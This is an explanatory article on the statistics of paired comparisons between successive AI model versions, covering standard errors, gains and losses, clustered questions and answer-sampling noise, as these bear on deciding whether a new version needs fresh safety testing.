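# Paired comparisons between successive AI model versions for detecting capability jumps

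## Two model versions and one set of questions

A paired comparison of two AI models compares their results on each question in a shared set. An unpaired comparison uses only the two average scores, as if each model had answered a different set of questions. The idea is much older than AI. A doctor who weighs the same patients before and after a diet is making a paired comparison, while one who weighs a group of dieters and a separate group of non-dieters is making an unpaired one. For AI developers, the method matters most when someone has to decide whether a new version of a model differs enough from the previous one to need a fresh round of safety testing.

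A model version is any distinct trained state of a model, released or not. New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes a system card, which reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, came out on September 1, 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed ten weeks later, on November 9. Some versions never reach the public. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company had by August built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, known only as Model 1 and Model 2, and its staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

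Developers also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during and after training, much as they compare releases. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives the scores of successive checkpoints on a coding test of just 19 items. The lowest score was 14, and scores rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints. GitHub shipped the checkpoints from steps 690 and 590 of its two training runs, each of which had the top score in its run.

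This kind of test, a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, is called a benchmark. The score is usually the average mark. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the score is the share of questions the model got right. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) observes that technical reports usually give such scores for several models at once, often a base model and versions of it that have had further training.

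A comprehensive assessment is the full set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and it takes a lot of time and work. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). No developer can assess every checkpoint this thoroughly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore provided for a less demanding preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have gone through the comprehensive assessment. If it was not, the policy required no further testing.

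Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It concluded in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the new version did not count as notably more capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had assessed in May, and that the policy required no new evaluations. It ran some automated tests anyway. A false alarm in such a decision leads to a round of unnecessary expert work, while a missed change can lead a developer to release a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has fully tested.

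### Level and change

A developer needs different evidence to determine whether a new version has reached some fixed level of capability than to determine whether it has changed since an earlier one.

Anthropic's 2025 policy contained both fixed thresholds and a comparison with earlier models. Its Capability Thresholds were levels, set in advance, at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model has that ability does not depend on what its predecessor could do, but judging whether it is "notably more capable" requires a specific earlier model for comparison.

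The September 2026 system card includes judgments of both level and change. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It also found that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5's cybersecurity performance. Neither kind of judgment can be inferred from the other, because whether an improvement crosses a threshold depends on both its size and how far below the threshold the previous version was.

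Whether a new model shows a capability gain also depends on the baseline. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but was somewhat more capable than its own predecessor on most cybersecurity tests. Evaluators who compare a new model only with the most capable existing one could miss this second kind of gain.

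It has become harder to tell whether a model has reached a given level of capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. By then it was relying partly on comparison with an existing model. It had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still lists capability thresholds and separately commits the company to publishing a risk analysis whenever it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed.

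Testing both versions on the same questions makes the estimate of the change between them more precise. If the benchmark contains an unusually easy batch of questions, both versions benefit, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that luck. The new version's own score still includes the luck, so pairing alone does not improve the estimate of its level. Pairing could help if the developer already knew the old version's level precisely, say from a far larger set of questions, because adding a well-measured gain to that level can give a better estimate of the new one.

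### The error in one score

Suppose a developer gives two versions of a model the same 500 questions. The old version gets 300 right (60%), and the new one gets 320 right (64%). Has the model improved?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a benchmark are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of that work, calls this population a "question universe". The aim is to measure the model's average score over the whole universe, and the observed score is an estimate of it. A different draw of 500 questions would have given a somewhat different score, and this chance variation is question-sampling noise. A model may also answer the same question differently on different tries, which adds answer-sampling noise.

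The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the score. If $s_i$ is the mark on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ the average mark and $n$ the number of questions, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

For marks of 0 and 1 this becomes, almost exactly,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

When the model answers each question once, the standard error includes both kinds of noise. It is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36 / 500}$, or about 2.15 percentage points, for the new version and about 2.19 for the old one. Because $n$ is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

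With several hundred independent questions, the scores from repeated draws would closely follow a normal distribution, and about 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true average. The 95% confidence interval, $\bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times SE$, will therefore contain the true average in about 95 of every 100 draws. For the new version, the interval is 64% plus or minus 4.2 points, or 59.8% to 68.2%. If the developer had set a threshold of 66% on this test, it could not tell whether the new version had crossed that threshold.

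An obvious objection to the starting supposition is that nobody drew the questions at random. People wrote or collected them, and the larger universe of questions is imaginary. Some benchmark authors openly accept this fiction. *L2-Bench* (2026) treats its 1,000 language-teaching tasks as a draw from a hypothetical larger population, and adds that its intervals leave out uncertainty about how the answers were judged. Another response is to compute a different interval. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) distinguishes an interval for the wider population of tasks from one for the fixed benchmark, which has no question-sampling noise because the questions are taken as given.

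The wider interval seems right for safety decisions, because the concern is how well the model can do the real tasks that the 500 questions stand for, not just the questions themselves. But the wider interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. If the questions represent the real tasks poorly, the standard error won't reflect that.

The formula also holds only if the questions are independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The 500 questions in the example are unrelated, so the simple formula is adequate.

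### The error in an unpaired difference

The new version leads by 4 points, and each score carries a chance error of about 2. If the two errors were independent, as they would be had each version answered its own draw of questions, their squares would add:

$$SE_{\text{new}-\text{old}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{new}}^2 + SE_{\text{old}}^2}$$

Here that comes to about 3.1 points. Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives the z-score, which is the number of standard errors that separate the result from zero:

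$$z = \frac{64 - 60}{3.07} \approx 1.3$$

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because two equally able versions would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. They would produce a gap of at least 4 points in either direction about one time in five, so the gain could easily be chance.

The difference could also be real and large. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +10 points, so a ten-point improvement fits these scores as well as a two-point decline does. A developer who read "not significant" as "no change" would claim far more than the 500 questions can support.

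Gaps of this size are common in published comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, points out that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. With 3,000 questions and scores near 60%, the formula gives the unpaired difference a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 2-point gap has a $z$ of about 1.6. On GitHub's 19-item test, even a 21-point gap, from 14 right answers to 18, has a $z$ of only about 1.9, and the normal approximation is rough with so few items. If a developer picks the checkpoint that scores highest on such a test, the choice will depend partly on luck.

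The unpaired calculation is practical because it needs only two published scores and their standard errors. Miller notes that it works even when the two models answered different random subsets of the questions. It can be applied to the Opus 4.1 addendum, where Anthropic reports that the new version responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its usage rules, give or take 0.29 points, against 97.27% for the old version, give or take 0.43. The difference of 1.49 points is nearly three times the combined margin of about 0.52, so it would be significant whether the reported margins are standard errors or 95% margins. The new version wrongly refused 0.08% of harmless requests and the old version 0.05%, a difference of 0.03 points that is well inside the combined margin of 0.11. These rates measure behaviour rather than capability, but the same calculation applies to both.

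Checking whether the two intervals overlap, instead of testing the difference directly, is too strict. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the difference between the scores has a $z$ of about 2.8, so the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap somewhat. In the running example they overlap widely, from 59.8% to 64.3%, and neither method shows a significant difference.

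Both methods also leave out the fact that the two versions answered the same 500 questions. The totals show only that the new version got 20 more of them right. It may have kept all 300 of the old version's right answers and added 20, or lost 180 of them and gained 200 others. Scores of 60% and 64% are consistent with anywhere from 20 to 380 flips, meaning questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

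*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies such losses by tracking the old version's correct answers through five updates of small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Twenty gains and no losses would be very hard to attribute to chance, while 200 gains and 180 losses easily could be. Which of these produced the 4-point difference, and how much does the error shrink when the developer compares the answers question by question?

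## How shared questions reduce the error in a score difference

The answer depends on how often the two versions succeed and fail on the same questions. To find the paired error, the developer subtracts the old version's mark from the new version's on every question and treats the 500 differences as a single sample. A question that only the new version got right counts as +1, one that only the old version got right counts as −1, and every other question counts as 0. The average difference is still 4 points. Miller finds its standard error by putting the differences $d_i$, with average $\bar{d}$, into the formula for a single score:

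$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Pairing leaves the estimated gain alone and changes only the error around it.

### Where the saving comes from

Let $A$ be the new version's mark on a randomly drawn question and $B$ the old version's, with true averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from its own average, and the standard error of a score is the square root of the variance divided by $n$. The difference $A - B$ strays from its average by $(A - \mu_A) - (B - \mu_B)$. Squaring that gives

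$$(A-\mu_A)^2 + (B-\mu_B)^2 - 2(A-\mu_A)(B-\mu_B)$$

Averaged over all questions, the first two terms become the two variances, and the product in the third becomes the covariance:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The product is positive when both versions get a question right, because both marks are above average, and when both get it wrong, because both are below. It is negative only when one version is right and the other is wrong. If mostly the same questions are easy or hard for both versions, the covariance is positive, and the variance of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate variances. The unpaired calculation assumes independent errors, so it omits the covariance term.

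Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation $r$, which runs from −1 to +1. Miller uses it to write the paired error in terms of the two ordinary standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Successive versions often have similar scores and therefore similar variances. If both variances equal $\sigma^2$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, against $2\sigma^2$ in the unpaired calculation, so

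$$SE_{\text{paired}} = SE_{\text{unpaired}} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ the error falls by 29% and the variance by half. An unpaired comparison would need twice as many questions to do as well. (Miller's own worked example for $r = 0.5$ puts the cut in variance at a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. That looks like an arithmetic slip, since the paper's formula gives 1/6 − 2/24, which is 1/12.)

Pairing requires no extra work beyond recording each version's result on each question, but it doesn't always reduce the error. When $r = 0$, the paired and unpaired errors are equal, and if one version tended to succeed where the other failed, the paired error would be larger.

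### Gains and losses

For questions marked right or wrong, a two-by-two table holds everything the calculation needs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use one to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has damaged its accuracy. The same arithmetic works for any two versions. Suppose that in the running example the new version gained 50 questions and lost 30:

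| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 270 | 30 (losses) | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 50 (gains) | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 320 | 180 | 500 |

With $G$ gains and $L$ losses among $N$ questions, the difference in scores is

$$D = \frac{G - L}{N}$$

The variance of the individual differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The square is 1 for every flip, whichever way it goes, and 0 for every other question. The average square is therefore the flip rate, $F = (G+L)/N$, and the variance of the score difference is

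$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{F - D^2}{N}$$

Here the flip rate is 80/500, or 16%, and the difference is 4 percentage points. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.16 - 0.0016)/500}$, about 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 in the unpaired calculation. That makes $z$ about 2.2, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points. The gain is now significant at the 5% level, which it was not in the unpaired calculation.

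Now suppose the new version gained 90 questions and lost 70. The scores are still 60% and 64%, but the flip rate has doubled to 32%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, $z$ is about 1.6, and the interval runs from −0.9 to 8.9. This gain is not significant. The table sets these two patterns beside three others that give the same scores:

| Gains | Losses | Flip rate | Correlation $r$ | Standard error (points) | $z$ |
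|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4% | 0.92 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 30 | 16% | 0.66 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 70 | 32% | 0.32 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 108 | 47% | 0.00 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 180 | 76% | −0.61 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The result is significant with up to 42 losses and not with 43 or more. A reader who has only the two published scores cannot work out the number of losses, and so cannot tell whether a gap of this size is significant. Larger gaps can be significant under every possible pattern of flips, as a rise from 60% to 75% on 500 questions would be. As long as $r$ is positive, a gap that is significant in the unpaired calculation will normally stay significant after pairing. But when the unpaired calculation finds no significant difference, this is often just because it left out the covariance.

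A developer that does not want to release its question-by-question results could publish $r$ alongside the scores and standard errors, so that outsiders could calculate the paired error. Miller recommends that technical reports include this correlation, along with the paired differences and their standard errors.

### Questions on which both versions agree

In the first table the versions agreed on 420 of the 500 questions. Those questions contribute nothing to the net gain of 20. They don't affect the test either, which is less obvious, since $N$ appears in the formula for the error. To test whether a gain could be chance, the developer asks how large the error would be if the versions were equally able. The true difference would then be zero, the $D^2$ term would drop out, and the standard error would be $\sqrt{G+L}/N$. Dividing the observed difference by this error cancels $N$:

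$$z = \frac{(G-L)/N}{\sqrt{G+L}/N} = \frac{G-L}{\sqrt{G+L}}$$

With 50 gains and 30 losses, the score difference divided by its standard error is $20/\sqrt{80}$, or about 2.2, whether the benchmark has 80 questions or 80,000. McNemar's test, covered later, is based on this calculation. If the developer added a thousand questions that both versions answered correctly, the measured gain would shrink from 4 points to 1.3, but the error would shrink in the same proportion, so the conclusion would not change.

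Kübler and colleagues therefore advise testers to drop questions that are unlikely to flip, because those questions cost money to run and don't help show whether one version is better. They cut MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, by almost half while keeping most of the questions that flipped.

Counting only the questions whose results flipped between versions works well for testing whether anything changed, but less well for measuring how much. If 80 of 500 questions flipped, a net gain of 20 questions is 4 percentage points on the full set and 25 on the 80. A developer whose rule sets a margin in percentage points has to say which set the points refer to, and must not redefine the set after seeing the results.

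### How strongly real versions correlate

Anthropic's summary of Miller's work reports that frontier models' question scores have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular benchmarks. By the $\sqrt{1-r}$ rule, pairing would cut the error by between 16% and 45%. In the running example, $z$ would be about 1.6 at the bottom of that range and 2.4 at the top, so knowing the typical range of correlations is not enough to determine whether the difference is significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb equivalent to $r \approx 0.5$.

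There is reason to expect successive versions from one developer to correlate more strongly than rival models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on the leaderboard with the relevant data, for models with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even across companies. This agreement differs from $r$, which depends only on whether each answer is right, but it suggests that the models find the same questions difficult.

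The direct evidence on version updates is more modest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tests each of five updates on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions and gives enough counts to calculate the correlations and both kinds of $z$. The gains below are approximate because they come from rounded accuracies.

| Update | Change (points) | Gains | Losses | $r$ | Unpaired $z$ | Paired $z$ |
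|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 259 | 277 | 0.59 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 288 | 234 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 428 | 365 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 520 | 274 | 0.45 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 643 | 217 | 0.41 | 11.6 | 15.1 |

All five correlations, from 0.41 to 0.59, fall in the middle of the range for frontier models. Even so, the Mistral update and the newer Qwen update are significant only with pairing, while the two largest gains are significant either way. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the largest current systems.

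Correlations can be much higher. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured them between models ranked next to each other in the top ten of a public MMLU-Pro leaderboard. Four of the nine pairs had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, four had 0.45 to 0.58, and one had 0.75. In a separate set of 40 comparisons among five open models, pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). The factors closely followed the theoretical $1/(1-r)$.

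Compressed copies of a model are also close to the original. Kübler and colleagues give typical figures of 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate. At those values, pairing cuts the variance to a fifth of its unpaired value, which implies an $r$ of about 0.8. With errors that small, they could attribute a drop of 0.79 points across several benchmarks to real damage in one compressed model. $r$ probably depends more on how much training separates two models than on whether they share a name. If so, pairing should help most with neighbouring checkpoints and minor updates, where changes are also hardest to detect.

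Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested whether the middling correlations could arise because the versions differ very little and most flips are models answering borderline questions differently from one try to the next. Cacioli asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher overall. By Cacioli's criterion, it had reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably deteriorated on 254. The median shift among those 560 questions was nine answers in ten, far too large to be random variation between tries. The net gain was small because large, real improvements and deteriorations mostly offset each other.

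Losses of this kind also occur in commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade the relevance of passages to search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the humans more often than version 3.1 did, yet it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly.

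Such changes raise the flip rate in a paired comparison, which makes a given average gain harder to establish. The average can also be near zero despite large improvements on particular kinds of question, which a developer looking for dangerous abilities would want to examine separately.

### When questions come in groups

The paired formulas, like those for single scores, need correcting when several questions share a passage or when a benchmark translates one problem into several languages. A new version that is better at reading a certain kind of passage may start answering all five questions about one such passage correctly, and those five gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

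Suppose the 500 questions in the running example came from 100 passages with five questions each, and that whenever one question in a passage flipped, the other four flipped the same way. The two-by-two table would not change, but the 50 gains would come from 10 passages and the 30 losses from 6. The developer would in effect have compared the versions on 100 items, so the standard error would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, from 1.8 points to 4.0, and $z$ would fall from 2.2 to 1.0, leaving little evidence of a gain.

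Real data usually lie between full independence and this extreme. Miller's clustered standard error covers the whole range. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference on question $i$ in group $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations of one group's differences from the overall average. These largely cancel if gains and losses are scattered at random, but if the group's questions improve or worsen together, the deviations add up, and squaring their sum makes the group's contribution large.

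For single scores, the size of the correction varies widely between benchmarks. Besides the threefold increase on DROP, Miller found that grouping multiplied the error by 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test. The correction for a difference between versions may differ from these figures. If both versions fail every question about an obscure passage, grouping increases the error in each score, but the differences on those questions are all zero. Pairing removes the difficulty that the versions share, so the correction for a difference reflects only any tendency for one version to do better on particular groups.

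That tendency can be strong. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects and recalculated how many questions each pair of neighbours on the leaderboard would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size observed. For most pairs, the grouping changed the number moderately. But the fourth- and fifth-placed models were 6.6 points apart, and most of that gap came from specific subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough. Allowing for the groups raised the number to 13,621, which is more than the whole benchmark contains. Of the nine pairs, the number that the benchmark was too small to separate rose from four to six.

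Whether subjects should count as groups is debatable. In its summary, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit that was randomly drawn, such as a passage. Nobody drew the 14 subjects from a larger pool, and a developer who only wants to generalise to new questions in the same subjects does not need to treat them as a random sample. A developer who wants to know whether the new version is better at academic questions in general, including subjects the benchmark leaves out, has more reason to do so. Kotawala presents the result as a sensitivity check, and the verdicts do depend on the grouping. Random groups gave four inseparable pairs, while grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. Version updates can be uneven across subjects. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 gained on Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but lost ground in physics, while Qwen3 lost ground in law.

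The clustered formula is also reliable only when there are many groups. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation behind these intervals.) Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On small benchmarks with grouped questions, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true value less often than their stated rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly. A specialised test of a dangerous ability may have a few dozen tasks built around a handful of scenarios. On such a test, a paired $z$ slightly above 2 is weak evidence of a gain, even after the correction for groups.

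## Randomness in a model's answers and repeated sampling

If the developer put the same 500 questions to the same two versions again, some of the 80 flips would disappear and new ones would appear. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a routine called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single early pick can change the final answer, so running the same model twice on the questions will also produce flips, even though its ability hasn't changed.

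A developer can count how many answers flip by chance by running the old version twice. If its answers differ between runs on 12% of the questions, a 16% flip rate between the old and new versions is probably due more to chance than to any change in the model.

### Splitting the paired variance

Let $a(x)$ be the new version's chance of getting question $x$ right on a single try, and $b(x)$ the old version's. Wang splits the variance of a paired difference into two parts, which for right-or-wrong marks are

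$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x[a(x)-b(x)]}_{V_q} + \underbrace{E_x[a(x)(1-a(x)) + b(x)(1-b(x))]}_{V_a}$$

$V_q$ is question-sampling noise. It is large when the new version does much better on some questions and worse on others, because the average gain then depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains. $V_a$ is answer-sampling noise. A version that succeeds half the time on a question adds 0.25 for that question, while one that always or never succeeds adds nothing.

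Pairing can reduce only $V_q$. The covariance behind its saving comes from questions that are easy for both versions or hard for both. Luck in the answers has no such link, because the two versions sample independently, so their answer-sampling variances simply add up. To reduce $V_a$, the developer has to ask each question $K$ times and use the average mark, which divides that part by $K$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_q + V_a/K}{N}}$$

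In the running example the paired variance was 0.158. Suppose repeated runs show that 0.120 of this is answer-sampling noise and 0.038 is question-sampling noise. In the unpaired calculation the answer-sampling part would still be 0.120, but the question-sampling part would be 0.350. If the difference stays at 4 points, the errors are:

| Answers per question | Unpaired standard error (points) | Paired standard error (points) | Paired $z$ |
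|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Averaging several answers per question barely reduces the error of the unpaired comparison, because most of that error comes from question sampling. Once pairing has removed most of the question-sampling noise, averaging ten answers per question cuts the remaining error by almost half. More than ten answers would help little, since only more questions can reduce $V_q$.

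More questions reduce both parts, so if new questions cost nothing, the developer should ask each one once and keep adding questions. Good questions are often expensive, though. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the best number of repeats for a single model's score on a fixed budget, and the same reasoning works for a paired difference. If a new question costs $c_q$ and one more answer from both versions costs $c_a$, the best number is

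$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_a}{V_q}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

With the variances above, and a question that costs 25 times as much as a pair of answers, $K^*$ is about nine.

To use this formula the developer needs separate estimates of $V_q$ and $V_a$, which takes at least two answers per question from each version. The obvious estimate of $V_q$, the variance of the differences between average marks, is too high because those averages still contain some answer-sampling noise. Wang's correction subtracts it:

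$$\hat{V}_q = \text{Var}_x(\bar{a} - \bar{b}) - \frac{\hat{V}_a}{K}$$

With five answers per question in the running example, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.062 instead of 0.038. Adding questions would not remove this bias, because it is the same on average for every question. Wang tested the estimates on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers each. Without the correction, the typical error was about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The standard error of the averaged difference does not need this correction, because the remaining answer-sampling noise is part of that difference.

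### Which part is larger in practice

Wang measured these variances for every pair of models, using millions of scores on individual questions from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For MATH500, each model answered each question about 1,000 times. For SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix 500 real bugs in software projects, the leaderboard has one attempt per task, so Wang could estimate only the total noise. The plots leave out pairs whose scores were more than five standard errors apart, because it is already clear which model is better.

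In most paired comparisons, answer-sampling noise was the larger part. On MATH500 the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half of the one from answer sampling. This makes averaging far more useful than it would be for a single score. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
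|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Each method removes only one of the two kinds of noise. Meta's Llama 3 report used unpaired confidence intervals of about ±7 points on this kind of test, and Wang notes that many differences in the report's table are too small to be significant by that method.

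For a single model's score, by contrast, question sampling adds more noise than answer sampling. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested models on 99 recent coding problems and found that answer-sampling variance was typically about a third of question-sampling variance. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five tries or failed all five. This is consistent with Wang's finding, because subtracting one score from another doubles the answer-sampling variance but cancels much of the question-sampling variance. If answer-sampling variance is a third of question-sampling variance, answer sampling becomes the larger source of noise in the difference once the two versions' chances of success correlate above about two-thirds across questions. Answer sampling also limits the correlation $r$ between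 single marks, which on these coding problems would be only about 0.75 for the median model even if both versions had identical chances on every problem.

Wang also found that the total paired variance is easy to predict. It is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. Since that is also the variance of one model's marks, the standard error of a difference is roughly the ordinary standard error of a single score. Wang explains this with an idealised case in which both versions have the same chance $u$ of solving a given question, and most questions have a $u$ near 0 or 1. If $u$ follows a particular U-shaped distribution, known as Beta$(p, 1-p)$, the average of $u(1-u)$ is $p(1-p)/2$. Two independent versions double it:

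$$E_x[2u(1-u)] = p(1-p)$$

This rule lets a reader who has only the published scores make a reasonable guess at the standard error. For scores of 60% and 64% on 500 questions, it gives a standard error of about 2.2 points and a $z$ of 1.8. The $z$ in the running example is higher because those two versions are more alike than a typical pair.

The rule has exceptions. When models score near chance on a multiple-choice test, the noise is closer to the unpaired value. One coding agent did not fit the pattern on SWE-bench Verified because it used a fixed filter where other agents drew another answer from the model. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Wang also did not correct for grouped questions.

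Answer-sampling noise does not dominate in every version update. Cacioli found large, reliable shifts between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on more than a quarter of the questions. Such shifts create much question-sampling noise, which averaging repeated answers would not remove. A developer should measure how much of the noise comes from each source for the two versions being compared before running many repeats.

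### Temperature and long tasks

Lowering the temperature takes less compute than averaging repeated answers, but it may not reduce the total noise. Temperature controls how often the sampler picks less probable tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Wang compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from answer sampling at 0.8 and from question sampling at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. A likely reason is that a low temperature turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A slight difference between versions can then make one almost always right and the other almost always wrong. This would leave the developer worse off, since averaging removes answer-sampling noise but not question-sampling noise.

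Some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with which other requests the computer is processing, and they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation between runs at temperature zero. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature zero did not reliably reduce the difference.

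In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens. Then one set out to search for a piece of code and the other to check the source files. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

Temperature can also change the ability being tested. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A developer who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may measure a weaker system than the one users will have.

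On these long tasks, nearly all the noise in a paired comparison may come from answer sampling. DeepSWE-preview with a second set of tools solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Over 500 tasks, that implies an answer-sampling variance of about 0.11 per task, or 0.22 for two similar agents. Wang's rule predicts a total paired variance of 0.23. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that repeated runs are especially worthwhile here. With that standard deviation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. These figures apply to the same 500 tasks and exclude question-sampling noise.

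### Noise between checkpoints

Training also adds randomness. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion parameters. The models' answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, long after early training. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

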